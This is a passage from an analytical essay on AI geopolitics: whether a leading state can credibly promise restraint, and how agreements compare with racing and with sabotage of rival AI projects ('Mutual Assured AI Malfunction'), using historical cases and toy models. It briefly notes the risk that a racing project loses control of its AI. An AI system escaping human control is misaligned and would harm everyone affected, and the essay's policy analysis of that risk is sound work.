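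Trade can give a state a reason to keep cooperating, but Jervis thinks it is rarely if ever enough to prevent war between states with large and diverse economies. He describes how Ethiopia asked for a guarantee that a neighbouring French territory, now Djibouti, would not join a hostile alliance after independence. A spokesman for the territory replied that the railway between them was already the best guarantee, because the territory needed the revenue. Between larger economies, trade did not stop the First World War, and the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War.

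Decisive advantage would weaken these ties further. A state with very capable AI could learn to make many of the things it now imports, and it could demand the rest under threat. A supplier would keep its leverage only over goods that the leader needed but could neither make nor seize. Chips might be one such good if the owners of a foreign factory could wreck it before the leader seized it. But a leader that this threat could restrain would not yet have a decisive advantage in the strict sense. Supply chains may therefore be more useful for preventing or delaying such an advantage than for restraining a state that already has one.

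Continued cooperation could still be very useful to the leading state. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), expects AI-driven change to come in many small steps and unevenly across the economy, with years of work between a discovery and its practical use. A country could then be far ahead in software while still depending on others for manufactured goods. But the leader would have good reason to reduce that dependence, because a partner can exploit it. Jervis mentions that Charles de Gaulle got his way by threatening to break up Europe's Common Market, which the other members did not want to lose.

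Third countries can also make aggression less worthwhile. Japan won a war in 1895 but then had to give up gains because other powers aligned against it. Bismarck found it harder to get other states to help him preserve the status quo after 1871 because his earlier wars had made them distrust him. In both cases, the other states could still resist or withhold their help. But Patell and Guest point out that a state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system, or care much less about how others treat it.

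The leading state would still face these consequences if its advantage covered only one rival. A country that could disarm China but not Russia would still have to worry about Russia's response, and it might need its allies' bases and factories. If it could defeat every other state, its allies would be as powerless against it as its rival.

### Law and opinion at home

A domestic court or legislature does not lose its authority when other countries lose their armies, so in principle domestic law could still restrain a government that no foreign state could punish. Patell and Guest therefore consider whether American institutions could make a promise of restraint more credible.

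They find few reliable legal limits on a US president's use of force at present. The Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal war, but presidents have often used limited force without asking first. The executive branch argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits unauthorised operations to 60 days, and that its strikes on Syria in 2018 did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration argued that its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear programme did not need approval either, although some members of Congress disagreed.

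New legislation might not close the gap. A 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Covert action is even harder to control, because in "extraordinary circumstances" the president can restrict reports to eight congressional leaders and keep renewing that restriction. Patell and Guest warn that exceptions like this could keep Congress uninformed indefinitely. Congress could tighten these exceptions, but it passed none of the three war powers bills that Patell and Guest list.

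Public opinion might help if voters punished leaders for breaking their word. Patell and Guest cite Takei (2025), a survey experiment set in East Asia that found reputational costs can make assurances credible. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. A dominant government would presumably tell voters that breaking the promise had benefited the country.

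War can also be unpopular because it disrupts the country that fights it. Jervis attributes much of the peace after the Napoleonic Wars to memories of such disruption. Liberal statesmen feared that large armies would lead to despotism, and conservatives feared that war would lead to revolution. If machines could win a war quickly and without mass mobilisation, most of that disruption would disappear.

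Domestic restraints can therefore survive decisive advantage only if the people who control the AI remain answerable to everyone else. A superintelligence that made a coup easy would threaten domestic law as well as the foreign rival. These restraints also vary widely between countries. In China the courts answer to the Communist Party, so Americans would have little reason to expect Chinese law to restrain a dominant Chinese government.

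### Abundance and the reasons to dominate anyway

If AI made everyone rich, the leading state might gain little by taking what a rival had. Jervis notes that states are less tempted to expand when they can reach their goals in other ways, or when the territory would be costly to garrison and hard to absorb. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could do better by outgrowing its adversaries than by ruling the world as a tyrant. They think this would give it a real reason to keep the promise, though probably not one strong enough to make the promise credible by itself.

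A large economic lead strengthens the argument. A country 15 times as rich as its rival would increase its wealth by less than 7% by taking everything the rival had, and one 1,000 times as rich would gain 0.1%. This reason to cooperate does not depend on anyone's ability to retaliate, so it would still apply to a state with a decisive advantage.

Between equally rich countries, the effect of abundance depends on whether the stronger one is sure to win. Suppose a state values each doubling of its wealth equally. Two such states have 2 each, and one considers seizing the other's wealth. Success would give it all 4, and failure would leave it with 1. It would gain or lose one doubling, so it needs a better than even chance of success. Now suppose AI makes both states a hundred times richer, but failure would still leave the aggressor with 1. Success would still gain it one doubling, from 200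 to 400, but failure would lose it between seven and eight, so it would need a more than 88% chance of success.

So abundance can make a state far less willing to gamble. But abundance doesn't help if success is certain, because the state can still double its wealth at no risk. The state would stop being tempted only if it had as much as it wanted, and some wants are hard to satisfy, since AI can't produce a second Taiwan and growth can't give every country the most prestige.

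Security is probably a stronger motive than greed. In one version of their model, Patell and Guest include the leader's fear that a rival it leaves alone will develop powerful AI and erase the lead. A government that wanted nothing from its rival could still break its promise out of this fear. Jervis describes how states that are satisfied with what they have expand to protect it. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found a new area that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

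A dominant state might leave its rivals their land, government and wealth but forbid them to build advanced AI. This would not break the pledge that Patell and Guest propose, which covers only the survival of other states. Beijing might find that pledge easier to believe than a promise to let China catch up, because the United States would give up much less by keeping it. But China would have to accept being permanently weaker.

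### Good behaviour before the advantage arrives

Until it becomes dominant, the leader has an obvious reason to reassure its rivals, because they can still attack. Patell and Guest argue that a preventive war with a near-peer would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it was likely to win. They point out that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. According to Jervis, some American defence analysts even argued around 1960 that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack.

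This motive disappears once the rival can no longer attack. An aggressive government would have the same motive, so the leading state's good behaviour before that point is weak evidence that it will show restraint afterwards.

Fear of attack can still have a lasting effect if it persuades the leader to help preserve the rival's ability to retaliate. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that the United States show restraint in using new AI capabilities. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His strategy relies more on resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting AI facilities, strengthening infrastructure and keeping many ways to retaliate.

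In the earlier example, resilience keeps q low. Neither state then has to believe in the other's good intentions, because both can still punish a breach. An ambitious leading state would dislike this arrangement but might accept it while it still feared attack. The arrangement would have to keep up with new technology, since missiles that are safe today might not be safe from what AI makes possible in ten years.

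### Larger gains and different aims

Patell and Guest raise two general objections to promises that depend on the leader's incentives. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the gains from dominance could far exceed any penalty that seems large today. Suppose a country placed assets worth a year's output in foreign hands and agreed to forfeit them if it broke its promise. If its economy then grew by 30% a year, after twelve years those assets would be worth only about 4% of its annual output.

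Growth by itself does not make cooperation less attractive. If every payoff in the earlier game were 100 times as large, the threshold would still be 44%, because only the ratios matter. Cooperation becomes less attractive when a penalty stays fixed while the economy grows, or when dominance gains value faster than cooperation does. If cooperation were still worth 3 and dominance were worth 20, a 10% chance of success would be enough to make a breach worthwhile. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts, though the loss of artefacts seems very unlikely to deter a government that could gain world supremacy.

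Their second objection, which they call the type shift problem, is that a government's aims may change before it gets the advantage. Regular diplomacy can give the rival fresh evidence about the leader's aims, but the rival may still notice a change too late.

The length of the lead matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an aggressive government takes power and uses its advantage to destroy a rival's independence. The chance that this happens at some point is about 10% over two years, 40% over ten and 92% over fifty, and a later, kinder government might be unable to undo the damage. A promise could therefore be fairly safe during a short lead and almost worthless during a permanent one, even if most governments would keep it in both cases.

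Patell and Guest answer that a promise may work without being fully believed. A rival that doubts the promise still has to decide whether to attack, and attacking is costly too. In their model, the rival holds back if

**p ≤ c/V_B,**

where p is the chance that a restrained government has turned aggressive by the time it gets the advantage. The rival loses c if it starts a preventive conflict and V_B if the leader uses its advantage to destroy its independence, both compared with a peace in which the leader keeps its word. If a preventive conflict would cost the rival 80% as much as losing its independence, it tolerates up to an 80% chance of betrayal. If it has some form of sabotage that would cost it only 10% as much, it tolerates only a 10% chance. The model assumes that the attack always stops the leader, so a rival that thought its attack might fail would tolerate more. If the rival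 also doubts that the United States will ever get a decisive advantage, several weak measures together might be enough to keep it from attacking.

This is a good answer to the claim that a promise is useless unless it is certain to be kept. But it only addresses the decision to attack, and a rival can also respond by speeding up its own AI programme. If the rival sees that as much less harmful to itself than a war, a much smaller chance of betrayal will be enough to justify it. Beijing may therefore keep racing even if the promise persuades it not to bomb American data centres.

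## Compare an agreement with racing and with preventive action

A government that distrusts a promise of restraint still has to choose some other policy. Premise 6 is that racing or preventive action will serve it better than an agreement. The flaws in an agreement are not enough to establish this premise, because racing and preventive action have flaws too.

### A leaky agreement or a dangerous race

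Finishing first brings supremacy only if the lead becomes decisive. If a state had a 30% chance of finishing first and then a 20% chance of turning its lead into supremacy, racing would give it a 6% chance of supremacy. Both figures are invented, and there is little basis for better ones. China would also start with fewer advanced chips than the United States, partly because of American export controls.

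The argument about promises assumes that the race does produce a winner, so grant it that. In the following illustration, supremacy is worth 1, a lasting balance under an agreement 0.5, subjection 0.05 and catastrophe −1. As in the earlier example, each project that races adds a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that keeps an agreement while its rival secretly breaks out ends up subjected, unless the rival's system causes a catastrophe first. It can expect 0.85 × 0.05 − 0.15, or about −0.11. In an open race both projects add risk, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops to 72%. A state with a 30% chance of winning if nothing goes wrong can then expect

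0.72 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05) − 0.28 ≈ −0.04.

This is only slightly better than being cheated, so the state should prefer the agreement unless it thinks a successful breakout is very likely.

| The state's chance of winning an open race | The agreement is better if the chance of breakout is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | any level |
| 30% | 88% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 70% | 43% |
| 90% | 20% |

With these numbers, a likely loser should accept even a very unreliable agreement, and the state most likely to win is the hardest to satisfy. An agreement that froze an unequal balance worth only 0.3 to the weaker state would lower the threshold at even odds from 66% to 49%. A state that prefers the agreement to an open race might still break it. For example, a laggard might sign and then race in secret while the leader pauses, a temptation that Roussel and colleagues found in their model.

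The 15% is probably too low for a bitter race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that officials who can't bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They contrast this with the first atomic test, for which Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high. They also think a full-speed attempt to automate AI research would probably end in loss of control, even with the best safeguards now available.

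Racing also changes what the rival does. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of strategic interactions, which is more realistic than a single choice to race or hold back. An American superintelligence project in the desert would be visible from space, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait for it to finish. American officials might react as strongly to a Chinese project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about a government's response to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

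A state that estimates its chance of winning by comparing its laboratories with its rival's may therefore be too optimistic, because the rival may not let it finish. Delaney argues that if China is very likely to attack a racing project and the United States is very likely to back down, the best American strategy may be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Racing in secret is a problem, however, because a hidden race is exactly what the other side fears.

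### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the best-known case for preventive action. They argue that the great powers can already sabotage one another's AI projects, so a state that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still retaliate after being struck first.

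*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The paper argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the standoff it describes, needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not long treaty negotiations. Delaney distinguishes the claim that this standoff will arise by default from the claim that governments should try to bring it about. Readers often conflate the two, although accepting the first does not require accepting the second.

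MAIM requires a state to detect a dangerous project in time, reach it, and delay it by enough to matter, all without starting a wider war.

A state considering preventive action must know what a rival's AI project is doing as well as where it is. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on espionage and satellites, and would add inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Delaney thinks that an acceleration lasting months or years would give China time to notice, although it could miss a sudden breakthrough in algorithms. But a country can add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that no single step seems worth an attack.

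Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. This reply is only partly convincing, because a border shows both sides when an aircraft has gone too far, and AI research has no border. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats these words in his later essay on RAND's Geopolitics of AGI site and adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it altogether. The attacker therefore has to act early, when its evidence is weakest.

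The two sides seem to have different targets in mind when they discuss whether an attacker could reach the project. Hendrycks and colleagues picture one enormous facility. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and they estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Mazarr pictures a whole industry, with hundreds of targets that neither country could hit on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney notes that computing power is very concentrated now, which favours the attacker, but that developers might learn to spread their training across many sites. MAIM may therefore be plausible against a few vital facilities today, but much less plausible against an industry that has prepared for it.

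In Powell's model, a large enough shift in power can justify a war because the war settles the division of power for good. Sabotage doesn't settle it, because the rival keeps its researchers, its knowledge and most of its money. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. If the United States led China by a year and didn't strike back, a six-month delay would halve its lead. If it did strike back and delayed China by six months too, the lead would be unchanged, though both countries would have more time to work on safety or to negotiate.

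### Keeping an attack limited

To keep the conflict from spreading, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to know in advance how the other would escalate, and they recommend building data centres far from cities. They also favour disruption that leaves few signs, since it causes less diplomatic trouble. These recommendations conflict, because deterrence works only if the target knows that somebody attacked and why, and a laboratory that blames its failure on bad luck will try again.

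An open attack sends a clearer message but is far more dangerous. Data centres also serve the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so the victim might think a wider war had begun. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might mistake a serious threat for another of these. He thinks China could show it was serious by escalating gradually, which would leave time to negotiate. That may be right, but a government that has just been attacked has to guess whether the next attack will be larger.

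Mazarr's most important objection is to the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, a government could wait for an unmistakable attack before retaliating, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike before anyone had attacked it, based on a judgement about someone else's research. Mazarr also wants both countries to disperse and harden their AI facilities, while Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortifying the largest data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Fortified facilities would make a first strike less tempting, but would also make it harder to stop a breakout by force.

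Hendrycks and colleagues' appeal to the 1972 treaty counts against the claim that no agreement is possible. The standoff they propose is meant to replace promises, but it would be more stable if the rivals promised to stay vulnerable to each other. Either side could probably detect the other breaking that promise by building underground, since large underground construction takes years.

### How likely is preventive action?

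Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks MAIM into three premises and attaches a probability to each:

- China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70%, as mentioned earlier).
- If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

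Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The result would be 39% if every estimate were ten points higher and 15% if every one were ten points lower. The same figures also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down, a worse outcome that he doesn't single out. That would include an American retreat into protected data centres as well as open war.

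Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and rate the probability of preventive war as low in absolute terms. They disagree with Delaney less than it seems, because his second premise includes cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, which need not lead to war. Burdette and three other researchers reached a similar view about AI and war more generally in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. RAND summarises the article as describing possible pathways to war that are not worth losing sleep over.

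Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The usual argument is the opposite, that the laggard attacks the leader out of fear. A plausible reason for their finding is that the leader is stronger and has a better chance of getting away with an attack. If they are right, a promise by the United States not to attack Chinese AI projects might matter as much as a promise about how it would use superintelligence. The first promise would also be easier to judge, since China could retaliate if the United States broke it soon.

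*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a version of the same paper, has the same two findings. According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, it names four things that determine the pressure to attack: how leaders expect power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting benefit from being first. Even an imperfect promise can make conflict seem less inevitable, because a government that thinks it has a fair chance of being left alone has less reason to conclude that it must fight eventually.

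Clark, who writes the newsletter and co-founded Anthropic, sees a dilemma here for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack. Keeping quiet is hardly better, because leaders who see no danger also see no need for an agreement. The effect probably depends on which danger they hear about, since fear of a rival's supremacy is a reason to attack the rival, while fear of losing control of AI is a reason to slow down at home too.

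### The choices the argument leaves out

A threatened state has more options than the three in Premise 6, which are to race, attack or live at its rival's mercy. It can also catch up without trying to win, protect its ability to retaliate, accept a weaker position, or wait until it knows more. It can do several of these at once, and most of them leave it free to sign an agreement later.

China could try to stay close enough to the United States in AI to prevent a decisive American advantage, which is less demanding than reaching superintelligence first. Delaney lists confidence in this strategy among the reasons China might not attack. The strategy depends on AI progress accelerating fairly slowly, or on China being able to copy American models until late in the process, and a shortage of chips could defeat it. It also has much of the danger of racing, since a country hurrying to keep up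 may skip the same precautions.

A state that protects its weapons doesn't have to keep up in every branch of AI. Frelinger and Mueller recommend an American strategy of this kind, which would make the country's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without seeking to win the race or restrict progress. Like the extra submarines and decoys discussed earlier, these measures are useful even if the feared breakthrough never comes. They are least useful if AI advances too fast for anyone to put them in place.

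States have accepted a rival's lead before. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States lived with the Chinese bomb after 1964. The political scientist Graham Allison counts sixteen cases in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war, so acceptance is far from guaranteed. None of the other four involved a rival that could disarm everyone else. Acceptance is therefore a realistic response to a large lead, but it is much harder to imagine states accepting permanent dominance.

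Waiting is valuable when a state expects to learn whether it needs to attack. In the earlier illustration, fighting now is worth 0.3, and peace is worth 0.4 if the rival can't win easily later and 0.05 if it can. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the state will know within a year which is true, it can wait, then keep the peace in the good case and fight in the bad one. Waiting is better than fighting now as long as a war next year would still be worth more than 0.2 in the bad case, meaning that the delay reduces the value of attacking by less than a third.

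The case for waiting fails if a state would learn nothing from a year of watching, or if its rival could become invulnerable in a week. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and date are unclear. For now, waiting seems to be the policy. Mazarr says that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which no moment of profound disadvantage is approaching.

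### When a threat supports an agreement

States may also keep an agreement because breaking it would invite preventive action. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state threatening sabotage can demand inspections, which the target may prefer to being attacked by mistake. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would also be willing to limit its own AI development if the United States slowed down.

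Suppose an undetected breakout is worth 1 to the side that cheats, and keeping the agreement is worth 0.5. If the other side catches the breach but only resumes the race, the cheater still gets 0.3. Inspectors then need more than a 71% chance of catching a breach in time, or cheating is still attractive. If the other side would instead disable the project and leave the cheater with nothing, the chance needs to be just above 50%, so the threat of preventive action can make up for weaker inspection.

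Debs and Monteiro's argument that rivals can deter a visible weapons programme supports the same conclusion. According to Political Violence at a Glance, the argument requires a programme that takes years to pay off, which gives a stronger state time to attack. An AI programme could meet this condition while the country was building huge data centres, but might not during the last few months if new algorithms on existing chips could produce a sudden leap.

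The threat also has to stop once the target complies. The United States would have no reason to accept limits if China would go on attacking American laboratories anyway, or if China exempted itself from the limits. Delaney thinks that attacking American projects while racing ahead at home would probably provoke escalation.

A list of data centres drawn up for inspectors is also a list of targets, so a state that fears attack will want to hide the facilities that an agreement requires it to declare. Inspectors also make mistakes. If the chance of a false alarm leading to an attack were 2% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in twenty years would be about a third. A threat of force is much less likely to destroy the agreement if consultations and a second inspection must come first, though this also gives a real cheat more time.

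### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

Governments faced a similar choice during the American atomic monopoly, when Washington and Moscow both proposed agreements to prevent an atomic arms race.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946, written for the State Department with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as a leading contributor, treated promises as a weak safeguard. It argued that inspectors alone could never police national atomic industries, because the same materials and plants could serve power stations or bombs. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any country found operating such a plant would be in breach, whatever it said about its intentions. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a state that seized those on its territory would alarm the others without gaining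 a monopoly.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, then settle the details of control. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

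Either order would have required one country to take its risk first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic commission endorsed the main American ideas by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections, with special investigations of suspected violations. The Western countries thought this far too weak, while Soviet leaders saw foreign inspectors as spies who could find targets for American bombers.

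The Baruch Plan's failure was partly a commitment problem. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and may have wanted the bomb whatever the terms. Many Americans were also in no hurry to give up their monopoly. The failure therefore doesn't show that a deal both sides wanted collapsed only for lack of trust.

Some people did call for preventive action. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. In a July 1950 poll, 14% of Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union at once. But preventive action never became policy. That September, after his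 navy secretary publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace, President Truman told the country that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

Moral objections and military weakness both contributed to this restraint. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee under Air Force general Hubert Harmon reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff on what the planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would achieve if war broke out. It expected the bombing to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. It did not expect the bombing to make the Soviet Union surrender or to leave the Soviet army unable to advance into Western Europe. The committee still considered early use of the bombs a great advantage in a war that had already started. But if the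 Soviet army could still overrun US allies, that advantage was not decisive and was a weak reason to start a war.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Less than two months earlier, the CIA had estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953 and the earliest possible was mid-1950. A state that relied on this estimate to attack just before its rival succeeded would have waited too long. The United States responded to the test by enlarging its arsenal and, in January 1950, by deciding to develop the hydrogen bomb. So the failure of the Baruch Plan led to a race, as the argument about promises predicts, and the race ended the monopoly without preventive war. Preventive war remained a temptation after the monopoly ended. In 1953 Eisenhower privately wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best moment, and he did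 not approve a policy explicitly rejecting preventive war until late 1954.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The atomic case is in some ways too reassuring. The American stockpile grew from nine bombs to fifty in two years, which gave the Soviet Union time to catch up, whereas an AI lead might grow much faster if the leader's systems took over the research. Fifty bombs were also too few to disarm the Soviet Union, but the argument about promises concerns an AI lead that could disarm a rival. American leaders accepted the end of a monopoly that had never given them control over Moscow, and they might have decided differently if it had.

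In other ways the comparison with the early atomic era is too gloomy. The United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons today, whereas the Soviet Union could hardly reach American cities in 1949. Open preventive war would therefore be much more dangerous now than it would have been then, which supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. Leaders who worry about losing control of AI also have a safety reason to want their own programmes stopped, which a Soviet leader who expected the American bomb to stay under control did not have.

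The most troublesome difference concerns sabotage. In 1946 the United States had no easy, deniable way to set back the Soviet programme by six months, so it had to choose between a terrible war and waiting. States now have options in between, and the atomic monopoly offers almost no evidence of how often states would use such options. Inspectors would also have different things to look for. Uranium plants had few civilian uses in the 1940s, and even with stolen bomb designs the Soviet Union needed years of mining and construction. The same data centre can serve hospitals and train a dangerous model, and a thief who copies the finished model needs only enough chips to run it.

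## Look for partial agreements that need less trust

An agreement over all future power has to settle now how the winner will treat everyone else, and it has to hold after the losers can no longer enforce it. A narrower agreement avoids this problem if each side can respond to a breach for as long as the agreement lasts. For example, the United States and China can agree on whom to call when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network without first agreeing on who will be stronger in 2040.

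Narrow deals can still shift power. A cap on training runs holds back the leader more than its rivals, and inspectors learn about the sites they inspect. A state might therefore refuse a small concession because it expects the concession to weaken its position in later negotiations.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

Fearon studied this worry in a 1996 conference paper, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, which Powell sets out in detail. In his model, two states divide a territory, and the more of it a state holds, the more likely it is to win a war. In each round, one state demands a new division, and its neighbour accepts or fights. Fearon found that the neighbour never fights, as long as a small concession changes the odds of winning only slightly. The demanding state makes each demand just small enough that its neighbour is indifferent between accepting and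 fighting.

Under that peace, one state can gradually give up all its territory. Suppose, for illustration, that a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory, the two states start with half each, and the discount factor is 0.9 a year. A war would cost the neighbour as much as two years' income from the whole territory. Under Fearon's condition, the demanding state can then take 2% of the territory every year. After fifteen years the neighbour has only 20% left, which isn't worth a war, so it gives up the rest without fighting.

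The result depends on power changing smoothly. If the next strip of land contains a mountain pass, giving it up may suddenly make the other state much more likely to win. The neighbour may then prefer to fight while it still holds the pass. In Fearon's version even a tiny jump can cause war between patient states, because he again counts the damage as a single loss. If war instead destroys a lasting share of the benefits, a jump is sure to cause war only if it meets Powell's earlier condition. When war destroys a fifth of the value, that takes a jump of at least 25 percentage points. (As before, a later victory that costs almost nothing would lower this threshold.)

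In AI, a small step might be to declare one more data centre or slightly lower a limit on training. The equivalent of the mountain pass would be the point at which AI systems take over AI research, if that happens suddenly, or the point at which one state can disarm the other. Nobody knows where these points are, so negotiators can't be sure a step is small.

### When small shifts add up

Small steps don't guarantee peace either. Colin Krainin, in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), showed that a long run of small shifts in power can cause a war that none of them would have caused alone.

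An extension of Powell's model, made for this text, shows why. Suppose power shifts in n equal steps, and the rising state's chance of winning goes from p to p + Δ over the whole period. The best peace the declining state can hope for is to get everything until the shift is complete. After that, the rising state will accept nothing less than it could win by fighting. The declining state therefore prefers to fight now if

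**(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − δⁿ(p + Δ)(1 − d).**

Here Δ is the sum of all the steps, and δⁿ is the weight the declining state gives to the time when they are complete. Suppose two states are equal, a war would destroy a fifth of the value, and one state becomes certain to win through ten steps of 5 percentage points. Each step is far below the 25 points that would cause a war, but the ten steps add up to 50 points, and the declining state fights if δ¹⁰ is above 0.75. At a discount factor of 0.9 a year, it fights if the whole shift takes less than about 2.7 years. If the shift takes ten years, the declining state has enough good years first to make peace the better choice.

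Fearon and Krainin reach different results because they make different assumptions about what shifts power between states. In Fearon's model, power shifts only when the weaker state accepts a demand, while in Krainin's it shifts on its own. AI progress is closer to Krainin's case, since American laboratories will keep improving their models whether or not Beijing makes concessions. An agreement that does not limit development therefore leaves this cause of war in place, while an agreed limit would let both states control how fast power shifts.

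### Bargaining over power itself

In Chadefaux's model, states can negotiate over their military strength as well as over whatever they are disputing. Every equilibrium is then peaceful, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising state gives up enough strength now that it will have no reason to demand more later.

His best historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was on course to overtake the British navy, and Japan was also building quickly. The treaty limited the fleets of five powers, and the United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 went further by placing the French and German industries that any rearmament would need under a common authority. The authority could impose fines but had no army. Its monitoring would still give early warning, and its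 rules were precise enough that a sustained breach would have to be deliberate. A similar arrangement might work for AI chips, since states need large numbers of them to train the most capable models.

Chadefaux also lists reasons why such bargains fail, and several of them apply to AI.

- **Some strength comes in lumps.** A state can't acquire half of its first nuclear weapon, and may not be able to stop halfway to automated AI research either.

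- **Knowledge is impossible to hand over.** Chadefaux replies that knowledge mostly matters in combination with material things, so a state can compensate by giving up more of those. This is difficult with AI. In their proposal for a halt, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. To hold capability constant by limiting computation alone, the parties would have to cut the limit to a third every year, and after five years it would be less than half a percent of where it started.

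- **The same resource brings both power and prosperity.** Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. A government might equally refuse to give up an AI system that could find new medicines as well as submarines.

- **The rising state may be less patient than the declining one.** It will then concede too little now for the sake of peace later. Chadefaux suggests that a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy may be the most dangerous pair, which is how China and the United States would be placed if the United States pulled ahead. He warns that nobody can readily observe how patient a government is.

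- **Other rivals are watching.** Strength that a state gives up to satisfy one rival is also missing when it deals with another.

Domestic opponents can also undo a bargain. A follow-up naval agreement in 1930 provoked an assassination attempt on the Japanese prime minister who had accepted it. In 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Even so, the treaty had limited battleships for more than a decade.

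### How large a yearly risk is tolerable

The earlier breakout example set a limit on the chance of a breakout over the whole life of an agreement. To find a yearly limit, suppose a declining state would get 0.4 a year by fighting now and 0.5 a year under an agreement. Each year there is a chance h that a secret breakout or an unexpected discovery shifts power against it anyway, after which it gets only 0.2 a year. Its discount factor is 0.9, and all these numbers are illustrative.

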